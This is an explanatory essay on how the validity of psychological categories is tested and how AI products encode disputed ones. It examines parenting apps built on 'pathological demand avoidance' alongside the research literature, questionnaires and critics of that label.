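# AI products built on disputed psychological categories

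## How a psychological category is tested and how software encodes it

Parents can download an app that gives advice on raising a child with "pathological demand avoidance", a condition that no major diagnostic manual lists. Other products sort pupils by "learning style", assign meanings to a baby's cries, or flag depression in a recorded voice. All of them rest on psychological categories, many of which are disputed, meaning that qualified researchers disagree about whether the category exists, where its boundaries lie or whether it is useful, or that nobody has tested it. Developers usually report how well their software assigns a label, which doesn't show whether the label measures anything. Psychologists worked out most of the methods for testing that in the 1950s.

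### Constructs and the evidence for them

Nobody can observe depression or intelligence directly. A doctor infers depression when a patient sleeps badly and has stopped going out, and a teacher infers intelligence from a student's written answers. Psychologists call such an inferred attribute a construct. *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) defines a construct as "some postulated attribute of people, assumed to be reflected in test performance".

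"Construct Validity in Psychological Tests" (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) grew out of a committee's attempt to specify what researchers should investigate about a test before anyone published it. An employer who wants to predict job performance can compare test scores with later job records, without needing to know what the test measures. For an attribute such as anxiety, no record counts as the attribute itself, so researchers need several kinds of evidence that a test measures it. Construct validity is the degree to which evidence supports reading a score as a measure of the construct it is named after.

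Cronbach and Meehl invented an example in which scores on a test correlate .50 with how much students' palms sweat when they are told they have failed a psychology exam. (A correlation of 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one.) Calling the test a measure of "anxiety proneness" is an interpretation, and academic ambition would explain the correlation equally well. But the scores also correlate .45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of how tense a student is, .68 with an existing anxiety scale, and hardly at all with social class or career aims. This pattern fits anxiety much better than ambition. The support for the anxiety interpretation comes from a web of predicted relationships, any of which could have failed. Cronbach and Meehl called this web a nomological network, and held that someone whose predictions keep failing cannot go on claiming that the test reflects the construct.

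Four years later, Campbell and Fiske's *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix* (1959) turned this into two requirements. A measure should agree with other measures of the same construct, preferably ones that use quite different methods (convergent validity), and it should not agree too closely with measures of different constructs (discriminant validity).

Plausible-sounding categories can fail the test of discriminant validity, which requires that a measure be distinct from measures of other things. A classic case is the George Washington Social Intelligence Test, which R. L. Thorndike examined in 1936. If social intelligence is a separate ability, its subtests should correlate more strongly with one another than with tests of ordinary mental ability, but they did not. Skill at recognising other people's mental states correlated .23 with memory for names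 and faces, supposedly part of the same ability, and .47 with vocabulary. The test produced scores, but the evidence gave no reason to call what they measured "social intelligence".

Measuring two traits by the same method can also make them correlate when they have little in common. In a 1934 study that Campbell and Fiske reanalysed, classmates' ratings of a child's courtesy and honesty correlated .74, while their ratings of courtesy correlated .13 with a word-association test of courtesy. The ratings probably largely reflected classmates' general opinion of the child. A product that takes all its measurements from one parent's questionnaire could have the same problem. Campbell and Fiske's design is still in use, and *Throwing Out the Bathwater but Keeping the Baby* extends it with newer statistical models.

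Researchers can also test a category by checking whether it predicts later outcomes. *Medical Large Language Model Benchmarks Should Prioritize Construct Validity* (Alaa, Hartvigsen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of the Beck Depression Inventory, a questionnaire from the 1960s. Researchers can compare its scores with a psychiatrist's diagnosis made at about the same time. They have also examined whether answers to its question about suicide are associated with later attempts and deaths. These outcomes have an advantage over a diagnosis because they do not depend on anyone's belief in the category.

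*Questioning Psychological Constructs* (2023), which uses autism as one of its examples, argues that constructs are composite and that any single measure covers only part of one. If that is right, we should expect some disagreement between measures, and a loose fit between a measure and a category is not enough by itself to reject the category.

### Reliability, validity and utility

Reliability is consistency. Two astrologers who know a person's date of birth will always assign the same star sign, but this perfect reliability is not evidence that star signs describe character. In psychiatry, the word usually refers to whether two clinicians working independently would give a patient the same diagnosis.

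The usual statistic for agreement between clinicians is kappa, which measures agreement after subtracting the amount expected by chance. Suppose two clinicians assess the same 100 children. Each gives a certain label to 20 of them, and 12 children get the label from both.

| | Clinician B applies the label | Clinician B does not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinician A applies the label | 12 | 8 | 20 |
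| Clinician A does not | 8 | 72 | 80 |
| Total | 20 | 80 | 100 |

The two clinicians agree on 12 + 72 = 84 of the 100 children, so raw agreement is 84%. If each had assigned 20 labels at random, we would expect both to say yes to 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of the children and no to 0.8 × 0.8 = 64%, giving 68% agreement by chance. Kappa is the agreement achieved beyond chance divided by the maximum possible beyond chance, which here is (0.84 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.50. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance, so 0.50 is considerably weaker agreement than the raw 84% suggests.

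The same table gives the figures that developers tend to report if software takes clinician A's place and clinician B's judgement becomes the reference standard that evaluators score the software against. Sensitivity is the share of people with the label whom the software flags, here 12 of 20, or 60%. Specificity is the share of people without the label whom it clears, here 72 of 80, or 90%. Positive predictive value is the share of flagged people who have the label according to the reference standard, here 12 of the 20 flagged, or 60%. Overall accuracy is 84%, though a program that never flagged anyone would score 80%.

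Positive predictive value also depends heavily on how common the label is. If the same software, with the same sensitivity and specificity, screens 1,000 children of whom only 20 have the label, it will flag 12 of those 20 and 98 of the other 980. Only about 11% of its flags will be right.

Validity is harder to define, partly because psychiatrists use the word differently. Zautra (2024) points out in *Psychiatry's New Validity Crisis* that construct validity concerns the interpretation of test scores, whereas debates about diagnostic validity usually concern whether the category stands for a real underlying syndrome. He thinks the confusion between the two has gone largely unnoticed, and that rival research programmes in psychiatry now each work to their own standard.

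Kendell and Jablensky (2003), in *Distinguishing Between the Validity and Utility of Psychiatric Diagnoses*, give a strict version of the psychiatric sense of validity. They consider a diagnosis defined by its symptoms valid only if researchers have shown a natural boundary around it, a "zone of rarity" where few intermediate cases occur, or a clear biological marker, such as the extra chromosome in Down's syndrome. By this test, most psychiatric diagnoses, including schizophrenia, had not been shown to be valid. Kendell and Jablensky added that most of the research needed to settle the question had not been done.

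They did not conclude that clinicians should abandon the diagnoses. A diagnosis has clinical utility if it helps in choosing treatment or predicting what will happen to a patient, whether or not it marks a distinct condition. (The phrase was already common, but *Clinical Utility as a Criterion for Revising Psychiatric Diagnoses* reports finding no other attempt to define it formally.) Validity in their sense is all or nothing, whereas utility comes in degrees and varies with the user. The concept of schizophrenia, for example, may be invaluable to a psychiatrist but of little help to a criminal lawyer. So evidence that a label helps specialists in a clinic does not necessarily mean it will help a parent using an AI product on a phone.

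Some psychiatrists reject this compromise. *Future DSM Repeats Past Mistakes* (Ghaemi and Ruffalo, *Psychiatric Times*, 2026) compares a manual of reliable but unvalidated diagnoses to a false dictionary, which it calls worse than useless. That seems too strong as a general rule, since a label can predict who will relapse without marking a natural kind. But the compromise works only if someone has shown that a category is useful, and nobody has shown this for several of the categories that software now uses.

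### How software encodes a category

Cronbach and Meehl discuss a psychiatrist who rates patients for "compulsive rigidity". One patient seems easy-going but leans over to straighten a crooked desk blotter, which makes the psychiatrist more inclined to rate him "rigid". If a company wanted to detect compulsive rigidity from the way people write messages, the category would enter its product at five points.

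The company first chooses a category, such as rigidity, though it could have chosen conscientiousness, anxiety or no category at all. This choice constrains every later step, because a program that can only output "rigid" or "not rigid" cannot report that rigidity describes people poorly.

The company next needs training labels, the categories attached to the examples from which a model learns. It might pay psychiatrists to rate several thousand people and then train a model to find patterns in the writing that go with a "rigid" rating. The model is then learning to predict ratings shaped by everything that influenced the psychiatrists, including the blotters. Where two psychiatrists disagreed, the company will probably keep only the majority view or an average, which removes the disagreement from the data.

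A company that builds on a large language model can do without labelled examples. Its developers write a prompt, a standing instruction that names the condition, describes it and tells the model how to respond. The model fills in the rest from its training text on the subject, which may be clinical research or parents' forums. This is quick and cheap, but the company may then have no labelled examples to test the product on, and so no accuracy figure.

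A trained model then produces a score, say 0.73. At best, this is the probability that one of the psychiatrists would have called this writer rigid. People can easily mistake it for a measure of how rigid the writer is, or for the probability that the writer "has" rigidity.

The company needs a threshold to turn a score into a flag. A lower threshold catches more of the people who have the label but wrongly flags more of those who don't, so the right choice depends on how harmful each kind of mistake is. Diagnostic manuals have thresholds too, and some have little evidence behind them. *The Diagnosis of Mental Disorders* (Hyman, 2010) notes that the main American manual requires six months of illness for a diagnosis of schizophrenia while the international one requires a month of symptoms, and that the choice of six has no empirical basis. Robert Spitzer, who led the 1980 revision of the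 American manual, said of the five symptoms required for depression that "4 seemed like not enough and 6 seemed like too much" (quoted in Aftab, *The Future DSM*, *Psychiatric Times*, 2026). When a company trains a product on such diagnoses, it adds its own threshold to the manual's.

Finally, the software puts the score into words for the user. "Your writing resembles that of people whom psychiatrists rated as rigid" is a modest claim. "You have a rigid personality" is a much larger one, and "your rigidity is causing problems at work" is larger still. A product could show any of these for the same score of 0.73, though each claim needs more evidence than the one before.

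### What accuracy against a label can and cannot establish

Suppose the company announces that its software agrees with the psychiatrists 95% of the time. That would be a real engineering result, and it would show that the psychiatrists applied the label consistently enough for a model to learn the pattern. It would not be evidence that compulsive rigidity exists or that the psychiatrists were detecting it. The calculation treats their labels as correct, so its result can't count for or against them. As Cronbach and Meehl wrote, "In some situations the criterion is no more valid than the test." A program that assigns star signs from dates of birth could reach 100% sensitivity, 100% specificity and a kappa of 1 without providing any evidence for astrology.

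A reasonable reply to this comes from the same paper. Thermometers were first checked against people's sense of hot and cold, and they became far better than that sense. Early intelligence tests were accepted because they agreed with teachers' opinions, and psychologists later came to trust the tests over the teachers. Software trained on the judgments of fallible psychiatrists might also become more accurate than they are.

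A measure can in principle improve on the criterion it was first judged against, as the thermometer did. Different observers got the same readings, samples of the same substance melted at nearly the same reading, the readings rose in step with pressure, and physicists eventually had a theory of heat that explained why. All of that evidence came from outside the original criterion. The equivalent for a psychological product would be scores that predict later outcomes or response to treatment better than measures of neighbouring constructs do. A few more points of agreement with psychiatrists would not help, because their judgment is the original criterion.

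### Four kinds of dispute

Disputed categories are not all disputed in the same way, and it matters which sort a product depends on.

Some products are marketed as reading a signal that nobody has shown to exist. An app that translates crying can work only if hunger and tiredness each produce a recognisably different cry. If they don't, the labels on the training recordings are guesses about the baby's situation, and a better model will only reproduce those guesses more accurately.

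Other categories belong to ideas that researchers have tested and failed to support. Learning styles are the best-known example. Research has not shown that matching lessons to pupils' study preferences improves learning, although pupils do have such preferences and a questionnaire may record them reliably. A developer who builds on such an idea needs evidence good enough to outweigh the existing results.

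Some proposed conditions, such as the demand avoidance in the parenting app, have little evidence for or against them. The behaviour may be obvious to everyone in the house, but it is unclear whether it forms a condition separate from those that clinicians already recognise, which is a question of discriminant validity. Further research could support either answer.

The most common disputed categories in medical products are recognised diagnoses whose boundaries are not agreed. People disagree about where depression stops, for example, though hardly anyone doubts that some people are severely depressed. Kendell and Jablensky cite population surveys in which minor changes to the definition of major depression led to large changes in how many people had it. Hyman points out that two people with the diagnosis may share only one symptom, because the manual requires five of nine. A model trained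 on one clinic's cases may therefore do worse at another, even if it is programmed correctly.

A single product can run into more than one of these. Depression, for instance, is a recognised diagnosis, but the claim that it has a distinctive sound in the voice needs its own evidence.

### Reification and the diagnostic manuals

Reification is the mistake of treating a provisional label as a real thing inside a person that explains the behaviour it was coined to describe. For example, someone might say that a child refuses to put on her shoes because she has a demand avoidance condition, when the only evidence of the condition is that she refuses to do things like put on her shoes. A label can still be useful shorthand for a pattern, but it becomes an explanation only when there is evidence of something beyond the pattern.

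Hyman saw this reification as director of the US National Institute of Mental Health from 1996 to 2001. He writes that most researchers knew the official diagnoses were working tools, but grant reviewers almost always required them and journals generally did too, so the diagnoses determined what anyone could study. For example, the official criteria for schizophrenia left out problems with memory and thinking, which cause much of the disability in that illness. The US Food and Drug Administration held that it could not accept those problems as a target for new drugs on its own, and it took a series of special meetings to work around the omission. Software can entrench a label in a similar way by fixing it in code and repeating it to every user. How labels affect the people who receive them is a separate empirical question.

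Two manuals give most psychiatric labels their official standing. The World Health Organization publishes the *International Classification of Diseases* (ICD), now in its eleventh revision, which covers all of medicine. The American Psychiatric Association publishes the *Diagnostic and Statistical Manual of Mental Disorders* (DSM), whose current edition is the DSM-5-TR. The association accepts proposals for changes to the DSM, invites public comment on those with enough evidence, and leaves the final decision to its Board of Trustees. According to Zautra, expert committees give most weight to evidence such as whether a condition runs in families, how stable the diagnosis is over time and how patients respond to treatment. They also consider practical matters, including whether clinicians need the category and whether it could do harm.

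Inclusion in the DSM is therefore informative, but less so than it seems. Aftab complains that the manual presents all its diagnoses as equals, though schizophrenia and disruptive mood dysregulation disorder, for example, are "continents apart" in how well researchers have validated them. Absence from the manual doesn't prove that a category is invalid, either. Postpartum psychosis, a severe illness that can follow childbirth, has no separate diagnosis in the DSM, and in *Postpartum Psychosis and Diagnostic Sclerosis* (2026) Aftab treats this as a bureaucratic failing rather than a judgment about the illness.

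In January 2026 the American Psychiatric Association published five papers on its plans to change the DSM, summarised in *APA Releases Roadmap for the Future of the DSM* (2026). An assessment would have four parts: the patient's circumstances and functioning, biological factors, the diagnosis itself, and symptoms such as anxiety that occur across many diagnoses. Clinicians could record a broad category when they lack the information for a specific one. According to Aftab, the committee accepts that DSM categories are not natural kinds and defends them on practical grounds. The committee also concedes that no biological marker is yet good enough for routine psychiatric diagnosis, except in Alzheimer's disease.

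Critics doubt that the plan goes far enough. Ghaemi and Ruffalo object that it adds biomarkers and social context but leaves open whether the diagnoses are real. Ruffalo would rank the diagnoses by strength of evidence, while Ghaemi would replace the system. An editorial, *The DSM needs more than revision*, argues that the plan risks making an already fragile design more complex.

The committee also proposed renaming the book the *Diagnostic and Scientific Manual*, and by May *Psychiatric News*' *Four Sessions Will Focus on the DSM in Progress* (2026) described the new name as settled. Michigan Public's *It's the foundation of psychiatric diagnosis* (2026) reports that the next edition will be an online "living document" with no strict release timeline. A model trained on today's diagnoses will keep today's definitions until someone relabels the data and retrains it.

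## Parenting apps for "pathological demand avoidance"

Some children resist almost anything an adult asks of them. They refuse to get dressed, brush their teeth or leave for a party they have talked about all week, and if a parent insists, they may scream, hit out or go limp. Some clinicians and many parents call this pattern pathological demand avoidance, or PDA. Others prefer "extreme demand avoidance" or "pervasive drive for autonomy", which keeps the initials but avoids the word "pathological". Many who use the label treat it as a profile within autism, a diagnosis whose own boundaries are disputed.

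### What the apps do with the label

Learning Yogi's *PDA Pro for Demand Avoidance* is a $9.99 iPhone app that the company calls the world's first for PDA. Its "PDA Translator" rewrites everyday demands in "PDA-friendly language". It might turn "put your shoes on" into "I wonder if your shoes are still by the door" (an invented example). The app also looks for "hidden patterns" in a child's meltdowns and has a space where parents can vent. Learning Yogi lists it under Lifestyle in Apple's App Store, where it has one rating, of three stars out of five.

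NeuraParent is a similar app for parents of neurodivergent children, "especially kids with PDA". It is listed in the online directory of the PDA Society, a British advocacy organisation that says it has no affiliation with the businesses it lists. According to its entry, the app learns about a particular child, suggests strategies in the moment and explains what lies "underneath challenging behaviors". It uses AI but is "not a chatbot".

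PDA North America, another advocacy group, sells a $39 course that teaches parents to do much of this themselves with AI tools. Parents learn to track a child's progress at school, draft emails to the school, and turn demands into "declarative language" (statements in place of instructions). The instructor, Kyle Wegner, is a father of two children with the PDA label who has worked in consumer marketing and has no formal training in software development.

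According to their sellers, none of these products decides whether a child has PDA. The parent decides that before paying, with or without a clinician's advice, and the software builds on that decision. Unlike a program that flags depression, these products have no score or threshold for the label, so there is no accuracy to measure. The company chooses the category and bases its advice on it. Public descriptions can also make the category seem more settled than it is. In *Baby Fold administrator authors book and app for parents of neurodivergent children*, a local radio station's report on another such app (Fogerson, 2026), the summary called PDA "a subtype of autism" without mentioning any disagreement.

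Learning Yogi says its technology is "trained on latest PDA research" but doesn't explain what this means. The phrase could cover anything from retraining a language model on journal articles to pasting a few summaries into a prompt. Much of the latest research questions whether PDA is a distinct condition, so a model that reproduced that research faithfully would include those doubts in its answers to parents.

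None of the three sellers cites a study of its product. The closest evidence offered is a statement that parents say NeuraParent makes them feel calmer and more connected to their children. A proper test of the translator would examine whether children co-operate more, or get less upset, when a parent uses the translated sentence instead of the plain one, and whether the difference is larger for children with the PDA label than for other children. If indirect phrasing works about equally well for all children, it is decent parenting advice, but the label adds nothing to it.

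### Newson's children and the questionnaires

The psychologist Elizabeth Newson coined the term "pathological demand avoidance" (PDA) in the 1980s, while assessing children for autism at a clinic in Nottingham. Some of the children partly fitted the picture of autism as clinicians then understood it, but seemed too sociable and imaginative. Newson and colleagues made the formal case for PDA in a 2003 paper, whose title called it "a necessary distinction" within the group of developmental disorders that then included autism. Newson originally described 12 children, and *The Measurement of Adult Pathological Demand Avoidance Traits* notes that many of them would probably meet today's broader criteria for autism.

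*Identifying features of 'pathological demand avoidance'* (O'Nions, Gould and colleagues, 2015) summarises Newson's account of children who obsessively resisted everyday demands and used social tactics to avoid them, such as distraction, threats or deliberately shocking behaviour. They were sociable on the surface but had little sense of pride, shame or their place relative to adults. Their moods changed fast, and they were at ease in role play. Newson also listed language delay, obsessions with particular people, a passive infancy and, in some cases, clumsiness or seizures. In Newson's view, the structure and routine that teachers normally recommended for autistic children did not suit these children, who did better with novelty, humour and demands that adults disguised by an indirect approach. Some forty years later, PDA Pro's translator automates the advice to disguise demands.

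In 2014 researchers turned the description into a 26-item parent questionnaire, the Extreme Demand Avoidance Questionnaire (EDA-Q), using answers from 326 parents. The PDA Society's *The Extreme Demand Avoidance Questionnaire (EDAq)* gives thresholds of 50 points for children aged 5 to 11 and 45 for those aged 12 to 17. When a child scores above the threshold, the parent is more likely to report that a clinician has identified something like PDA. The reference standard is therefore a parent's account of a clinician's use of a description that goes back to Newson. The questionnaire's items come from the same description, so agreement between the scores and the parents' reports shows that people are using the term consistently.

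The PDA Society says that the EDA-Q is not a diagnostic test and that a lower score does not necessarily rule PDA out, since some cases are subtle. That may be true, but it makes the idea of PDA harder to test, because low scores hardly count against it even though high scores count in its favour.

Discriminant validity was also a problem. O'Nions and colleagues report that many autistic children with behaviour problems, whom nobody had identified as having PDA, also scored fairly high on the EDA-Q. In a 2015 study, they looked for features that would set PDA apart. They picked 17 items from a long clinical interview for autism to match the core of the EDA-Q, then checked how often clinicians had recorded each one as a marked difficulty in 153 people, aged 5 to 53, assessed for possible autism. A feature that is common in the whole group can't identify a subgroup within it, so the researchers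 kept the ten items that applied to fewer than 30%.

Lack of co-operation, the interview item closest to demand avoidance, did not meet the cutoff, at 33%. The researchers kept it anyway because it is central to the concept. This was reasonable, but it means the defining feature of PDA was one of the less distinctive items on the list.

Because total scores on the resulting scale ran continuously from mild to severe, O'Nions and colleagues called their threshold for "substantial" PDA features somewhat arbitrary. Of the 153 people, 11 met it. Kendell and Jablensky's "zone of rarity" would appear as a gap in such scores. These scores showed no sign of a gap, but the sample, which clinicians had chosen partly because the people in it were puzzling, is too small and unusual to rule one out.

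Neither the DSM nor the ICD has ever listed PDA.

### What the reviews found

Green, Absoud and colleagues (2018) reviewed the literature in *Pathological Demand Avoidance*, whose subtitle gives their conclusion, "symptoms but not a syndrome". A syndrome is a set of features that go together and mark out a condition. Green and colleagues accepted that the children had serious difficulties. According to a later summary by the PDA Society, they found too little evidence for a separate syndrome and suggested describing such children with existing diagnoses, such as anxiety or oppositional defiant disorder (persistent anger, arguing and defiance), alongside autism. They also reported that using PDA as a diagnosis had sometimes changed how services handled referrals and had caused misunderstandings between professionals and families. They wanted the two sides to reach a shared understanding, with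 a plan fitted to the individual child.

The PDA Society found the title provocative but welcomed much of the content, including the advice that services should not turn these children away. O'Nions, Happé and colleagues (2018), several of whom helped develop the EDA-Q, objected to one part of the proposal. In *Demand avoidance is not necessarily defiance*, they argued that the word "defiant" suggests a child is being wilful, when the child may be using every available means to escape something that feels unbearable. They feared, as the PDA Society quotes them, that the diagnosis would encourage the "automatic use" of reward-based methods, and that bad management would make the behaviour escalate over time. The disagreement is partly about how parents should respond to the behaviour, and a trial could settle that part without agreement on what PDA is.

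A systematic review in the journal *Autism* found only 13 relevant studies by 2021. All identified PDA, directly or indirectly, from Newson's descriptions, and nobody had clearly explained how Newson's team arrived at the criteria. Most of the studies relied entirely on what parents said. They generally failed to consider other explanations for the behaviour, and none explored the views of people with the label. The reviewers could not conclude that the behaviours were uniform across children or stable over time.

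Critics call this pattern circular. Newson grouped certain children together because they behaved alike, then reported their shared behaviour as the features of a condition. Other researchers turned the list of features into questionnaires and gave them to parents who already thought the list described their child. The parents reported those features. Data gathered this way could not have shown that there was no such condition. Company and Rotella ask in the title of their 2026 systematic review whether PDA is "a veritable diagnosis or a case of circular logic".

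The same gap prevents anyone from ruling PDA out. *Demand avoidance phenomena* (2019), a critical commentary, finds no compelling evidence favoring any one account of what PDA is. The Transmitter's *Pathological demand avoidance in autism, explained* says the few robust studies on either side are small. PDA therefore belongs with the categories that researchers have barely tested.

### A new questionnaire and its 707 parents

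*The Demand Avoidance and Autonomy Questionnaire (DAAQ)*, published in November 2026, is the most thorough attempt so far to measure PDA. Carlozzi, Lai and colleagues (2026) set out to replace the EDA-Q with a measure built to modern standards. The paper deserves a detailed look because a company could easily cite it as proof that PDA is now "validated".

The team started with 67 questions, drawn from the literature, clinical experience and surveys of 15 parents, and refined them to 60. In November 2023 they emailed subscribers to At Peace Parents, a support service for parents of children with PDA, and 707 parents of children aged 4 to 17 completed the survey. Only 17% of the children had a clinical diagnosis of PDA. Parents reported PDA without a clinical diagnosis in another 74%, and the remaining 9% were suspected cases. The parents were 96% women and 91% white.

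The researchers then used factor analysis, which finds groups of questions whose answers rise and fall together. They ended up with 36 questions in three groups. The largest, with 20 questions, covers behaviour such as changing the rules of a game in order to win or destroying things when thwarted. Ten questions cover eating, sleeping and hygiene, and six cover toileting. The answers within each group were consistent, with reliabilities between 0.84 and 0.87.

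To test validity, Carlozzi and colleagues compared the DAAQ with other questionnaires that the same parents filled in. They decided that a correlation of at least 0.36 with the EDA-8, a short version of the EDA-Q, would count as convergent validity. Correlations below 0.36 with measures of other things would count as discriminant validity. These are some of the results:

| Other questionnaire | DAAQ behaviour | DAAQ basic needs | DAAQ toileting |
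|---|---|---|---|
| EDA-8 (demand avoidance) | 0.64 | 0.44 | 0.24 |
| Conduct problems | 0.43 | 0.25 | 0.18 |
| Emotional problems | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.13 |
| Hyperactivity | 0.26 | 0.09 | 0.12 |
| Autism traits | 0.32 | 0.21 | 0.16 |

Most of the correlations meet the researchers' thresholds, but two important ones don't. Toileting correlates too weakly with the EDA-8, and the behaviour scale correlates 0.43 with conduct problems, well above the limit of 0.36. Carlozzi and colleagues call the second result unsurprising because the questions overlap. They are right, because a question about whether a child destroys things will pick up conduct problems whatever its author intended. But the overlap matters because critics question whether PDA differs from existing descriptions of difficult behaviour.

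The 0.64 is less impressive than it looks. Squaring a correlation gives the share of variation that two scores have in common, here about 41%, which would be respectable if the two measures were independent. They are not. The EDA-8 also descends from Newson's description, and the same parent filled in both forms in the same survey. As with the classmates' ratings that Campbell and Fiske reanalysed, much of the agreement could come from a single rater's general opinion of the child. (The same effect could be inflating the 0.43. On the other hand, a sample in which nearly every child is difficult tends to shrink correlations, so neither figure is a good estimate for children in general.)

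A bigger problem is that the study had no comparison group. Every child in it had a parent who believed or suspected that the child had PDA. The DAAQ separated severe cases from milder ones within this group, but the study could not test whether it separates children with PDA from children with anxiety, ADHD or oppositional defiant disorder, because it included no such children unless their parents also suspected PDA. It also could not measure the DAAQ's sensitivity or specificity, which requires an accepted way of determining who has the condition.

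The DAAQ's scoring has the same limitation. A score of 50 is the average for these 707 children, and a score of 60 means a child's difficulties are worse than those of about 84% of them. Nobody knows what an ordinary eight-year-old would score. A parent who got a 45 from an app might be relieved that it is below average, without realising that the average is for children whose families had joined a PDA mailing list.

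The researchers split the children into high and low demand avoidance groups at 19 points on the EDA-8, and 395 of the 685 (58%) fell in the low group, even though the sample was recruited for suspected PDA. The cutoff may be in the wrong place, since nobody has established where it should go. It's also possible that many parents use the label for children whose main difficulty is something else.

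To its credit, the study tested some of its authors' own ideas. They had proposed that children with PDA engage in "equalizing", or trying to restore a sense of fairness or control, but the analysis did not support a separate group of questions for it. Questions about a quieter, internalised form of PDA were not retained either. Carlozzi and colleagues describe their central theory, that these children experience demands as threats to their autonomy, as a proposal that still needs testing. This is a reason not to build the theory into an app as fact, though not a reason to distrust the questionnaire as a research instrument.

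The DAAQ paper recommends using the DAAQ for research screening and for describing children's traits, and says that nobody should interpret the scores as diagnostic. Less cautiously, it also says that the DAAQ has "clinical applicability" and might in time inform a decision about the DSM.

Casey Ehrlich, who co-wrote the study, works at At Peace Parents, which supplied the sample. In a declaration for an earlier study, the University of Michigan identified Ehrlich as founder and chief executive of the business, which offers both paid and free services to PDA families. Ehrlich and Carlozzi hold the copyright in the DAAQ but license it for anyone to use for free. These ties don't discredit the data, but they do mean that the parents came from a group who had already learned about PDA from a company with a stake in the concept. Carlozzi and colleagues acknowledge that parents' existing beliefs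 may have shaped their answers.

### Families, clinicians and critics

Parents who use the label often do so because everything else has failed. The Australian Psychological Society's *How pathological demand avoidance (PDA) blew up* describes a mother named Rhodes whose daughter could not do even the things she wanted to do. Rhodes tried discipline, force and bribery, but her daughter only became more exhausted and distraught. Curtis and Izett (2025) interviewed ten mothers for *The experience of mothers of autistic children with a pathological demand avoidance profile*. The mothers described a shared understanding of PDA as one of the main benefits for themselves and their children. Interviews with ten mothers who accept the label can't show that it is correct, but critics still need a better explanation than lack of effort for why ordinary advice fails these families.

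The fullest clinical case for the label is *Identifying & Assessing PDA* (2022), practice guidance that the PDA Society, a charity, wrote with psychiatrists, psychologists, paediatricians and therapists in England. It acknowledges that clinical research is lacking and that its advice rests on experience and consensus. It argues that the profile helps people make sense of a puzzling child and points them towards a calmer, less direct approach. It also cites a 2020 analysis of 351 children that found statistically significant differences, on a standard autism assessment, between autistic children with and without a PDA profile. This is better evidence than parents' questionnaires because clinicians score the assessment by observing the child, but the differences could reflect either a distinct category or only a more severe form of something familiar.

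The contributors say that an experienced person can identify PDA relatively easily, but that other practitioners over-identify it. Both could be true, but the PDA Society invited these experts because they had published on the subject or had long-standing contact with the charity, so the guidance can't show whether clinicians who start out neutral would agree on who has PDA. A kappa score, measuring agreement between independent clinicians, would help. An app that leaves the decision to parents is even further from having that evidence.

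Christopher Gillberg of the University of Gothenburg and two colleagues called in 2024 for research into how common extreme demand avoidance is and what causes it. Existing estimates are uncertain. An earlier study by Gillberg's group in the Faroe Islands suggested that up to one in five autistic people might have PDA, but O'Nions and colleagues say it used a 15-item list that nobody had formally validated. The PDA Society's contributors think the profile is relatively rare. Woods (2024) replied to Gillberg in *Demand-Avoidance Phenomena* that researchers should also study the risks of the label.

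Woods, Damian Milton and Allison Moore are among the critics who have argued that much of this avoidance is rational. An autistic child may refuse to go to lunch because the school canteen is painfully loud, but an adult who doesn't notice the noise sees the child refusing an ordinary request. As Carlozzi and colleagues concede, Newson never defined what makes a demand "ordinary", and the answer differs between families and cultures. On this view, the label treats a mismatch between a child and a situation as a problem within the child. In the title of a 2020 paper, Moore asks who is being pathologised "and in whose interests". Price, a critic whom The Transmitter interviewed, describes a child's refusal as a "really powerful act of consent and self-advocacy".

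The strength of the rational account depends on what the children avoid. Supporters of PDA say that the children resist demands because they are demands, even when they enjoy the activity. If so, a child who loves swimming should resist being told to get in the car for the pool, even if nothing about the car or the pool is unpleasant, and that is hard to describe as rational avoidance. Critics can reply that many autistic people have trouble starting or switching between activities, pleasant or not, without any special aversion to demands. Researchers could separate these accounts by changing one thing at a time, such as the noise, the amount of warning or the wording of the request. Parents' questionnaires can't separate them because they record what a child does and rarely why.

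Rai, Rishworth and colleagues collected parents' reports on 795 children, including 475 autistic children with the PDA label and 171 without it. According to Embrace Autism's *Sensory overload may drive PDA* (2026), only sensory over-reactivity distinguished the two autistic groups once the researchers had accounted for anxiety and autistic traits. This is another survey of parents, and a correlation can't show cause. But if sensory distress lies behind many refusals, a translator would be less useful, because rewording "put your socks on" won't help a child who needs different socks because these ones hurt.

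### Low-demand parenting

Parents of children given this label are usually advised to try low-demand parenting, which means dropping the demands that can wait, giving the child more control and treating an outburst as panic instead of disobedience. Diekman, who wrote *Low Demand Parenting*, maintains that the avoidance has nothing to do with stubbornness.

No controlled study has shown that this approach works for children with the PDA label. The main evidence is a pilot study of Ehrlich's Paradigm Shift Program, a course that teaches parents flexible routines, joint problem-solving and "connection" rather than control. In the University of Michigan's *First U.S.-based study of parents and guardians*, Carlozzi says the programme had served thousands of parents since 2022 without any scientific evaluation. The researchers surveyed parents before and after the course, and 70% of those who completed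 both surveys agreed that it had improved their child's behaviour.

That figure leaves out parents who dropped out, who may have been the ones the course didn't help. There was also no comparison group, and families tend to sign up for a course when things are at their worst and would usually get somewhat better anyway. A *Psychology Today* column that QOSHE reposted, *It's Time to Rethink the "Anxiety Drives PDA" Narrative*, gives a much bleaker account of the same pilot. According to the column, the children's scores on behaviour questionnaires barely changed, and the only clear improvement was a small reduction in the parents' strain.

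The two accounts are compatible. A parent who is less strained after twelve weeks may sincerely feel that the child has improved, even if questionnaires about the child find little change. Relief for exhausted parents is worth having, but it's a different result from the one readers might infer from the 70% figure. Carlozzi says a larger randomised trial is needed to find out whether the approach works. The university also states that no evidence-based treatments exist for these children, and any company selling strategies to their parents ought to say so too.

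The column's author worries that low-demand parenting could make matters worse. If a child is anxious about school and a parent lets the child stay at home, the anxiety drops immediately, but this relief rewards the avoidance and makes the next morning harder. Researchers have linked this kind of accommodation to worse anxiety in children generally, though not specifically in children with the PDA label. Some clinicians who accept the PDA profile share part of the concern. In *Extreme/Pathological Demand Avoidance*, O'Nions and Eaton (2020) warn against reinforcing avoidance and recommend positive routines that gradually build a child's tolerance for demands, so an app that only softened demands would follow only part of their advice.

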